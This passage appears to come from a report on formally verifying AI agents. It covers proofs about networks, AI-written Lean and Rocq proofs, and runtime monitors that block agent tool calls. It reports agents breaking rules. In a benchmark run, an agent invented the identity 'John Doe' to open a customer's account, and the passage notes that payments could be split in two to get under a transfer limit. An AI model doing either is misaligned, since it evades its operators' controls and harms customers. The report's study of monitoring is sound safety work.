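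Computing time also rises steeply with model size. Answering a question about attention in the second layer took about 22 seconds per sample for GPT-2 small, but about 45 minutes for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights. The largest language models of disclosed size have around a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small, and agents built on such models may process many thousands of tokens before they act.

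### What the proofs say about reasoning

Most of these proofs establish local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. Liu and colleagues define this relative to the network's original answer, whether or not it was correct. A proof of local robustness for the invoice agent's handling of 1041-R would show that the agent makes the same mistake, a duplicate payment, for every input close to that one.

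Other properties in the competition are closer to what an engineer would want, such as limits on a network's errors when it predicts the state of a power grid, or the stability of a network that controls a quadrotor drone. These too concern only inputs and outputs, although that may be enough for a flight controller.

A few researchers have begun to prove properties of a network's internal computation. Zhang and colleagues studied two of GPT-2 small's attention heads, each of which carries out one attention calculation. Earlier researchers had found that both heads respond to repeated names, such as the second "Mary" in a sentence. Zhang's team tested whether each head's attention would stay on the same token when the input shifted by up to 0.0005. They certified this for one head in all 60 sentences tested, but for the other in only one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses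 verifiers to find circuits in vision networks that provably agree with the whole network across a region of inputs.

This is more relevant to reasoning because it can show that an explanation based on one example also applies to nearby ones. But it still certifies only a small step. Even if attention provably stays on the earlier "Mary", the model may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

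In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, rather than studying a small region around one input. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to write a shorter proof.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent across the models, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

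The researchers then studied how the models worked. A model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number rises by one, and the model copies whatever it attends to. Given the list 12, 60, 7, 63, it gives roughly 40 times as much attention to 63 as to 60, so it outputs 63.

Each proof has two parts. A program reads the network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy, and a mathematical argument shows that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. Where their explanation of the network was incomplete, the program had to assume the worst case.

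The first shortcut relies on the model's structure, which guarantees that if the model is right on certain simpler lists, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original list. Checking only the simpler lists takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and still proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. Since the model pays little attention to numbers well below the largest, a proof can group these numbers and use the worst case in the group each time. This takes about 2^21 operations, but the proven accuracy drops to 70.2 percent, even though the models' actual accuracy is unchanged.

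Even the 70.2 percent depends on a careful calculation. A simpler version of the same proof guarantees only 34.9 percent, because it finds the worst value of two parts separately, and those worst values can assume different values for the same number in the list. Adding the largest h₁ to the largest h₂ makes the same mistake. The better version moves the average of the second part into the first, so less of the total depends on values that can't occur together.

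Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that matched the simple explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to assess any explanation of how a network works. A strong guarantee is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof is evidence that it is simple.

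This makes compact proofs unusual among formal methods. The theorem concerns only accuracy, and the brute-force proof guarantees higher accuracy than the others without explaining the mechanism. But a proof that is both short and tight is hard to write without a good explanation of the mechanism, so finding one is indirect evidence about how the network computes its answers.

### Errors that compound

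The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. In these models, a single matrix, or table of numbers, largely determines how much attention each input number receives. Gross and colleagues found that one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of this matrix, leaving only a small error. But the matrix is the product of several others, and multiplying them takes time. To save that time, the researchers approximated each of the others separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

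For example, if 100 errors are each either +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 10. A proof that cannot rule out every error having the same sign has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why a network's errors cancel. If so, understanding the network better would not remove the problem.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had worked out the networks' overall method but not how a layer of ReLUs carries out its part. The paper explains the layer's part and gives a formal proof.

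Researchers had to construct these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first one's activations at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features, ideally ones that people can interpret. The proof tracks how far this description can be from the real activations. If eₗ is the largest possible error at layer l, then:

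**eₗ ≤ Kₗ · eₗ₋₁ + tₗ**

Here Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and tₗ is the new error that the layer introduces. If each of ten layers can double an error, the proof has to allow for an initial error growing about a thousandfold, even if it actually shrinks. The paper's main experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. They produced useful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model.

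Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same ReLU, so the paper also tries training crosscoders in which one feature dominates. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a ReLU accounts for about 30 percent of the total on average. The training method raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss in the quality of the description. Proofs that consider only the strongest feature would then leave out less, but still too much for a guarantee about a complete language model.

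### Estimates instead of worst-case proofs

Another response is to estimate what a network will typically do instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the compact-proofs project, has taken this approach. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the group adopted the more specific goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs.

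The tiny network from the start of this section illustrates the method. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and we want the average of y. The exact answer is 1/3. We could estimate it by running the network on many random inputs, or we could calculate that x₁ − x₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/6, and pretend that it follows a bell curve. A standard formula then gives h₁ and h₂ an average of about 0.163 each, so y should average about 0.326. This is within 3 percent of the exact answer and doesn't require running the network. Unlike the bound y ≤ 1, the estimate comes with no guarantee.

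*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to larger networks. An MLP is a plain network of fully connected layers, like the ACAS Xu networks. The method calculates the mean and variance of the activations at each layer, how they vary together, and, for greater accuracy, how far their distribution is from a bell curve. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions needed about a thousand times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

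The method did particularly well on rare events. In one experiment, it used about as much computation as 5,695 random trials and estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 percent. Running that many trials would almost certainly not produce even one such event. Such an estimate could be valuable to the invoice company, which would otherwise need a huge number of trials to rule out a rare but disastrous payment.

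So far the method has been shown to work well only for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for supplier emails. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, this worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. To handle trained networks, they propose separating the weights into a structured part that training produced and a remainder that behaves as if random. They expect the separation will probably require records of the training process.

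The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes what the group hopes to achieve if its research succeeds. Developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan also includes an optional tool to determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons", which is close to checking whether an agent reasons soundly.

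## Proofs about what an agent produces

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model, but people often only need to know whether one thing it produced is right. If an agent writes a mathematical proof, a computer can check the proof without examining the network behind it. The result is equally reliable whether the agent guessed or reasoned carefully.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean and Rocq are two widely used ones. The user writes a statement and its proof. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems by one of a fixed set of rules.

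Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. We first define "n is even" to mean that n = k + k for some whole number k. If a = k + k and b = m + m, then:

**a + b = (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m)**

So a + b is also a whole number, k + m, added to itself. A Lean proof has to supply k + m and justify each rearrangement with a rule of arithmetic. If it supplied k + 2m instead, the last equation would be false and the kernel would reject the proof.

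Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, including programs that search for proofs. Bugs in those programs don't make any theorem less reliable, because the kernel checks every proof they find. A language model can also search for proofs. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) calls this one of the best uses for such models, because if a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

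Lean lets authors mark a step as unfinished and add new axioms, so a careless or dishonest author could still add the theorem itself as an axiom. A program can easily detect unfinished steps and added axioms, but misleading definitions are harder to catch. If a file defines "even" so that every number is even, the theorem about sums is true but worthless, and somebody has to read the definition to notice.

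People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof, which can save a lot of work. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working mostly on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. That proof contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

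### A new theorem about an old algorithm

Mathematicians already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but in November 2026 OpenAI's AI-produced mathematics included a new theorem about the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, dates from 1965 and takes about N log N operations for N samples. Nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

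Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the theorem concerns circuits made of gates, each of which multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. For any ε (epsilon) above 0, however small, there are constants c and C such that:

**c · N · (log N)^½ ≤ fewest gates possible ≤ C · N · (log N)^(½ + ε)**

OpenAI proved both bounds in Lean and put the statement in a short separate file, so that others can compare it with what the proof establishes. Maier found that the statement matches the paper. Within a day, a blogger known as Ikesan rebuilt the whole proof on a personal computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps, added axioms or shortcuts around the kernel. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement to 1/3, and the check correctly rejected the altered version.

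Ikesan's rebuild used Lean's standard kernel, so it couldn't reveal a bug in that kernel. Checking a proof with a second, separately written kernel reduces the risk of missing such a bug. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes a check of this kind on another OpenAI proof from the same day, about the number of operations needed to multiply matrices. The auditors ran the proof through one kernel written in C++ and another in Rust, and both accepted it.

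A paper can also contain results that no kernel has checked. OpenAI's Fourier paper includes a conclusion about multiplying polynomials that is not in the Lean version. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 of OpenAI's AI-written papers and passes on the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

A fully checked theorem may still not address what a reader cares about. If we ignore the constants, a million samples take about 20 million operations with the standard method and about 4.5 million with the best possible circuit, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five. Maier adds that the theorem covers only the number of gates, whereas real software spends most of its time moving data and reading memory. The theorem is therefore of little use to an engineer who wants faster medical scans.

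A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. If a mistake in the definitions makes it impossible for any circuit to perform a certain task, then "every circuit that performs this task has at least a million gates" is true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. Part of OpenAI's matrix paper concerns the work needed to tell whether a list contains a repeated item. Go Check Yourself extended this part to ordinary circuits and also proved in Lean that circuits of moderate size can do the task, which rules out this problem.

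### 123 software libraries

The same method works for programs, except that the statement describes how a program behaves and the proof has to cover every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse, for example to read a particular type of file. Such proofs have historically taken experts years.

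The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to the library. The researchers turned these tests into statements of the following form:

**for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally when run on x**

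EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "exits normally" rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their own code). Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the more than 2^500,000,000 inputs below the limit.

Claude proved the property for 239 tests in a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One of the bugs was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a block of memory.

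The proofs are about the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. But they assume that the processor is a RISC-V chip, that the program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as the researchers described it. Most phones and laptops have other chips, for which the same library compiles into different instructions. The theorems don't strictly cover those versions, though a bug in the source code would often have shown up in the RISC-V version too.

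Claude couldn't prove the property for some of the tests it attempted, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for some of those. Even a library with a proof may contain bugs in code that the tests never reach, or bugs that don't cause a crash.

Bugs that don't cause a crash are a serious gap in these proofs. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could still satisfy the specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Payment software that sent every transfer twice would have a logic bug. A proof can rule out such a bug only if somebody writes the rule it breaks into the specification.

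Some software already has a document that precisely describes what it should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. A version that ran without crashing but produced garbage would not conform. Few programs have such a precise description, so someone usually has to write one.

### Who writes the specification

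In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One such property is that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People still have to check the specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions that the proof rests on, which come to about 26,000 lines.

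People therefore have to trust only one line of specification or processor description for every 250 lines of proof. At 50 lines a page, though, the trusted part would still fill more than 500 pages, and an error in it could mean that a correct proof proves the wrong thing. An agent writes the specifications under human guidance, and separate agents write the proofs. The kernel accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification, so the proving agents can't weaken the specification to make the proof easier.

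Some projects lack this separation. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal version of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real but argue that such a run can't establish that the code is correct, because the proof covers only the formal version and its specification. If one AI model writes the formal version, the specification and the proof, it may make the same mistake about the software's purpose in all three, and the kernel will accept the result.

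Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need expert attention. They are still right, as the 123 libraries illustrate. Claude produced 180 million lines of proof for a property that a useless image library could satisfy. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that systems described this way can still have bugs. A buyer should find out which property the proof covers, on which inputs, and whether it concerns the software itself or a model of it.

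### Checking an argument written in prose

Agents give most of their answers in ordinary language, which a kernel can't check. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to extend formal checking to such answers. They asked an agent questions about software, such as why a program fails or whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

The method has three steps:

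1. The agent searches the code and writes an explanation in prose.
2. A language model produces a list of formal facts, such as "the value of x at line 10 flows to y at line 25".
3. A program called Soufflé applies fixed logical rules to determine whether these facts satisfy a condition that the researchers wrote in advance.

In one set of questions, the agent had to explain how a program came to use a piece of memory before storing anything in it. The condition requires a value that hasn't been set, a path from that point to another place in the code, and a use of the value there. If the explanation leaves out the path, Soufflé returns "don't know".

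A full check would have to establish two things:

**the code implies the agent's claims**

**the agent's claims imply the condition**

Sistla and colleagues check only the second and leave the first to future work. They illustrate the method with a five-line program that should output only zeros. Line 2 sets d to 2, and line 3 outputs d. Given these facts, Soufflé finds the violation. But if the language model mistakenly recorded that line 2 sets d to 0, Soufflé would find nothing wrong with line 3. Existing tools can extract many such facts directly from code, so it may be possible to close this gap.

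The researchers chose 20 real memory errors and ran the agent five times on each. Human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of those 88 and none of the other 12. Most of the valid explanations failed because the language model left out facts during translation. When the researchers repeated the translation five times and combined the results, the checker confirmed 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 errors.

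Combining translations, however, could let a bad explanation pass because of a single invented fact, since an extra fact can only help complete a chain. The researchers expect the formal checks to catch any inconsistencies, but an invented fact needn't contradict anything else on the list.

The second experiment asked whether 20 pairs of code fragments were equivalent. The agent was wrong about eight pairs, and the checker caught six of these errors:

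| Agent's answer | Checker's result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 9 |
| Wrong | Caught the error | 6 |
| Wrong | Missed the error | 2 |
| Right | Wrongly disagreed | 3 |

In one of the six errors, the agent wrongly assumed that a function called "has_value" was the exact opposite of one called "IsEmpty", because programmers usually name functions that way. The checker rejected the agent's answer, but only because it treats functions with different names as different, so it would have rejected the answer even if the assumption had been true. It also wrongly rejected a pair in which a programmer had only rewritten one kind of branching statement as another.

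This caution explains much of the result. The checker declared only three pairs equivalent, all correctly, and the other 17 different, although five of those were equivalent. It caught six errors, but in each the agent had called two different fragments equivalent, so a program that always answered "different" would have caught them too. The better evidence for the method is that it recognized three of the eight equivalent pairs without calling any different pair equivalent. Three is a small number, and the experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model far behind today's best.

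### Is this a check of the agent's reasoning?

The check covers at most a written argument, and sometimes that argument is not quite the agent's own. For the equivalence questions, the translating model works from the code the agent collected, so Soufflé compares the two fragments without the agent's assumption about "has_value" and "IsEmpty". This is closer to a second analysis of the code than to an inspection of the agent's argument.

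For the memory errors, the translation follows the agent's explanation more closely. But before producing the facts, a language model may look up missing code and reconstruct the path the value took. It could therefore repair a gap in the agent's argument, and the checker would then confirm the repaired version.

Even a perfect translation would establish only that the written argument is logically valid. Researchers have to use experiments to study whether that argument reflects the computation that produced the answer. A programmer who needs to fix the error may not care whether it does, since a correct explanation is useful however the agent arrived at it.

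The same is true of a Lean proof. The final file leaves out the failed attempts and doesn't record why the model tried one idea rather than another. Each proof is also evidence only about itself, so if an agent writes 100 correct proofs and then answers a question without one, the kernel's earlier checks don't cover the new answer. They show that the agent can find proofs, but a careless agent could build the same record by submitting thousands of bad attempts and keeping the ones that passed.

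### When checking the product is enough

Checking the product is enough if the specification captures everything people want from it. For someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, the Lean proof is enough. A mathematician who wants to understand why it is true may find 13 million lines of Lean less helpful than Wiles's 129 pages.

Part of the invoice agent's work meets the condition too. Suppose invoice 1041 lists 4,000 boxes at $1.90 and 500 rolls of tape at $1.20. If qᵢ is the quantity of item i and pᵢ its price, the specification is:

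**total = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ**

The two items come to $7,600 and $600, so the total of $8,200 is correct. Ordinary software can check a single invoice like this. A proof assistant is useful when the agent writes a program to calculate totals, because a proof can cover every possible invoice, including those with fractions of a cent. With such a proof, nobody needs to know how the agent thought of the program. But the total on 1041-R is also correct, so this specification would not prevent the duplicate payment.

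Now suppose the company withholds the $600 for the tape because it arrived a day late, and the supplier complains. The contract allows the company to withhold payment for "unreasonable delay". The driver had come on the right day, but the warehouse was full and a clerk asked him to return the next morning. The agent has to decide whether the complaint is justified, and it writes this argument:

1. The tape arrived one day late.
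2. A delay of one day is unreasonable.
3. The company may withhold payment for goods that arrive after an unreasonable delay.
4. Therefore the company was entitled to withhold the $600, and the complaint is not justified.

A proof assistant would accept a formal version of this argument, because the conclusion follows from the premises. But the supplier disputes whether the tape was late if the warehouse turned the driver away, and whether one day is unreasonable for packing tape. The kernel has no access to the delivery or to the clerk's conversation with the driver, and "unreasonable" is a symbol with whatever definition the author gave it.

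The company could define an unreasonable delay precisely, for instance as any delay of more than 48 hours. The agent could then prove whether a given delay met the definition. But the definition would excuse a supplier who delivered ice for a banquet 40 hours late. Adding an exception for perishable goods would fix that case, but the company would have to keep adding exceptions as new cases came up.

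A formal argument can still help with the complaint, because it separates the premises from the steps. The kernel can check that the conclusion follows, so a manager only has to compare the three premises with the contract and the delivery records. That comparison is useful only if the agent has also reported that the clerk sent the driver away, and the formal argument would not reveal that the agent had left this out.

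## Formal rules on what an agent may do

An agent's arguments are hard to translate into logic, but its actions are easier because every tool call has a fixed format, consisting of the tool's name and the values the agent gives it. Software placed between the agent and its tools can check each call against a rule and block those that break it. This doesn't require proving anything about the model's weights, since the software applies the rule whatever the model writes.

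### From a sentence to a state machine

Take the rule that approval must precede any payment above $10,000. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. G means "at every step", and O means "at this step or an earlier one". If *pay* stands for a payment above $10,000 and *approve* for a manager's approval, the rule is:

**G (pay → O approve)**

In words, whenever the agent makes a large payment, a manager has already approved. A program can turn this formula into a small state machine, which is a set of states and the events that lead from one to another:

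| Current state | Manager approves | Agent requests $10,000 or less | Agent requests more than $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval yet | Change to "approved" | Allow | Block |
| Approved | No change | Allow | Allow |

Suppose invoice 2087 is for $14,500. The agent reads it and asks a manager to approve it, and the machine stays in "no approval yet". The manager approves, and the machine changes to "approved". When the agent requests the payment, the software passes the order to the bank.

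In another run, the agent reads the invoice and requests the payment immediately. The machine is still in the "no approval yet" state, so the software withholds the payment order and returns a message that approval is needed. The agent can then ask the manager and try again. The software doesn't need to reread the history, because the current state contains everything the rule depends on. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a system that checks rules as an agent runs, takes only milliseconds per rule.

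The approval has to come from the company's approval system. If the software accepted the agent's statement that a manager had agreed, a single mistaken sentence would release the money. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable records of where information came from as a prerequisite for enforcing any rule that depends on history.

### Rules that compare one action with another

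After one approval, the two-state machine allows every later large payment, including $60,000 to a different supplier. A better rule has to connect each payment to its own approval. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language that can store values at one step and compare them with values at a later step. A company could use it to save the invoice number and amount when the manager approves, then allow one payment that matches both. The software permits a tool call only if the calls so far and the new one form the start of an allowed sequence.

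Most existing defenses are simpler and check one call at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. A typical one refuses any transfer above a set amount. An agent could get past that limit by paying invoice 2087 in two installments of $7,250, perhaps without intending to avoid it. A rule that covers the whole sequence of calls can add up the payments on each invoice.

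*VIGIL* (2026) uses three common patterns of rule. Precedence rules require one event to come before another, such as approval before payment. Absence rules forbid an event, such as the agent adding an account to the approved list. Response rules require one event to follow another, such as a ledger entry after every payment. Blocking works well for precedence and absence rules, because the software can stop the action that would break the rule. But the agent breaks a response rule by finishing without making the required entry, so the software has to keep the run open or make the entry itself.

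Some conditions can't be reduced to numbers and names, so *Sapien* also lets a policy include conditions in ordinary language, which a language model judges. A company could use this to check whether a supplier wrote in an email that one invoice replaces another, and so catch the duplicate payment of 1041-R. But the rule would be only as reliable as the model's reading of the email, which is the same kind of judgment that failed originally.

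If an agent writes out its plan in advance, software can check the whole plan. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that converts the plan into a state machine and checks it before the agent acts. Another tool, AgentProof, checks workflows that developers have laid out as diagrams. Dantas and colleagues report that 55 percent of the 18 workflows it checked broke a rule requiring human sign-off. Neither method covers steps that an agent decides on as it goes along, which is how most agents work.

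### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed the research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They followed PRISMA 2020, a standard procedure for systematic reviews, and searched six databases in May 2026. They found 71 different records, read 47 in full and included 38. Temporal logic was the most common formal method, used in 13 of the 38.

One reviewer originally selected the studies. In September, three authors independently screened the results of a repeated search and agreed on 32 of 37 records. But the repeated search returned only 13 of the 38 studies in the review, and it found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed. Another team might therefore have selected a rather different set of studies.

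The review also grades nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence. Two were "Moderate" and seven were "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Most of the seven rest on a single study in a narrow setting. The authors started every claim at "High" and marked it down for weaknesses, although GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". They advise stricter readers to lower every rating by one level.

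One of the "Very Low" claims is that enforcing temporal rules achieves 100 percent compliance in closed settings. The low grade applies to the measured results and how far they carry over to real deployments, not to the principle that software that checks every call should stop every violation it can recognize. In real deployments, the harder problems are writing the right rule and completing the task after the software blocks a call.

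### Translating a rule correctly

Few managers can write temporal logic, so many projects have a language model translate rules from ordinary language. The most cited evidence on such translation comes from a related task. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of puzzles into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The puzzles involved stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A PDDL file states the starting state and the goal, and a conventional program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

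The same puzzle can have many correct PDDL descriptions, so Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that determines whether two descriptions are equivalent, and used it to compare each translation with a known correct one. Of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 96.1 percent were readable PDDL, 94.4 percent described a solvable puzzle, and only 24.8 percent described the right puzzle. The best model the researchers trained for the task, a version of Google's Gemma 2, reached 34.2 percent.

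These figures are weak evidence of how well today's models translate payment rules, because the models tested date from 2024 and a puzzle is different from a safety rule. A good part of the failure also came from a technicality: models added object types that these versions of the puzzles don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers overlooked that mistake.

The lasting lesson is that a wrong translation can look perfectly good. About 70 percent of GPT-4o's translations led to a working plan for the wrong puzzle. The approval rule could go wrong in the same way. In temporal logic, F means "at this step or a later one", and a translator might write:

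**G (pay → F approve)**

This formula differs from the correct one by one letter, but it lets the agent pay first and get approval afterward. Software would enforce it without reporting a problem. The company could discover the error by running a few short sequences through the state machine, including one where payment comes first.

### What blocking does to the agent's work

An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, so a count of prevented violations has to be read alongside how much work the agent still completes. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured both for a household agent in a simulated home. One of its example safety requirements is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on.

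Their monitor uses estimated probabilities instead of a fixed rule. It starts from 30 recorded runs of each task and calculates how often each situation led to each other one, for instance how often the agent left the kitchen after turning on the stove. During a new run, it estimates the chance that the agent will stay safe. If this fell below 90 percent, the monitor either prompted the agent to reconsider or stopped it:

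| Monitor | Unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Prompts the agent to reconsider | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The drop from 40.63 to 14.07 percent is the 65.37 percent reduction that Dantas and colleagues cite. It came with a fall of about a fifth in completed tasks, while stopping the agent reduced them by more than four-fifths. The estimates also have no formal guarantee, which the researchers calculate would require hundreds of recorded runs or more.

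*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a bleaker result. According to its abstract, a safety check intercepted up to 94 percent of the agents' rule violations, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks successfully and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their collection and summarize it as showing that enforcement reduces safe success, but the details of the study support a different reading.

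Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with another language model playing the customer. In the basic version, the agent's tool calls ran directly. In the second, the model planned, proposed an action, and then checked the proposal. The third was the same, except that the checking step also received the safety rules. The researchers ran 165 tasks three times for each model and version, for a total of 2,970 runs. A script then searched the logs for violations, such as changing a booking before verifying the customer's identity or using an identifier the agent had made up.

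The checker in this study was the same language model with different instructions, so it could misjudge a proposal. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, although this happened in only 28 runs. The 94 percent figure is for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the retail tasks. Comparing the basic version with the one that had the safety rules shows how little the checker changed:

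| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed without violation, no checker | Completed without violation, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without a checker and, if anything, rose slightly with one. The study therefore doesn't show that blocking causes unsafe behavior or ruins otherwise good work. The clearest drawback was extra computation, as the versions with a checker processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

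Most of the violations involved made-up identifiers, which appeared in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a checker, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The lookup succeeded and gave the agent access to an account. A checker might well have allowed this, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. That helps explain why almost every run still contained violations even when a checker caught so many. Sah and colleagues instead recommend a fixed rule that rejects any identifier not found in an earlier result from the company's systems.

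*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested fixed rules of this general kind on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The rules were four short programs, called gates, which read the database before each change and reject any change that would break a policy. One gate blocks cancellations that the fare conditions don't allow. Another, a precedence rule, blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't yet read.

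With the gates, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini completed 42.0 percent of tasks, up from 29.6 percent, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same improvement. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in a single smaller experiment. Blocking improper cancellations helped because they would have left the database in the wrong state and failed the task. In one task, a customer gave false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation gate relied on the database.

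All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks stopped legitimate changes. Software enforces a badly written rule as strictly as a good one. The agent also has to find an acceptable alternative after a block, and in one task it kept running into the same gate and failed every time. The guarantee also fails if a gate crashes, because the software then lets the change through.

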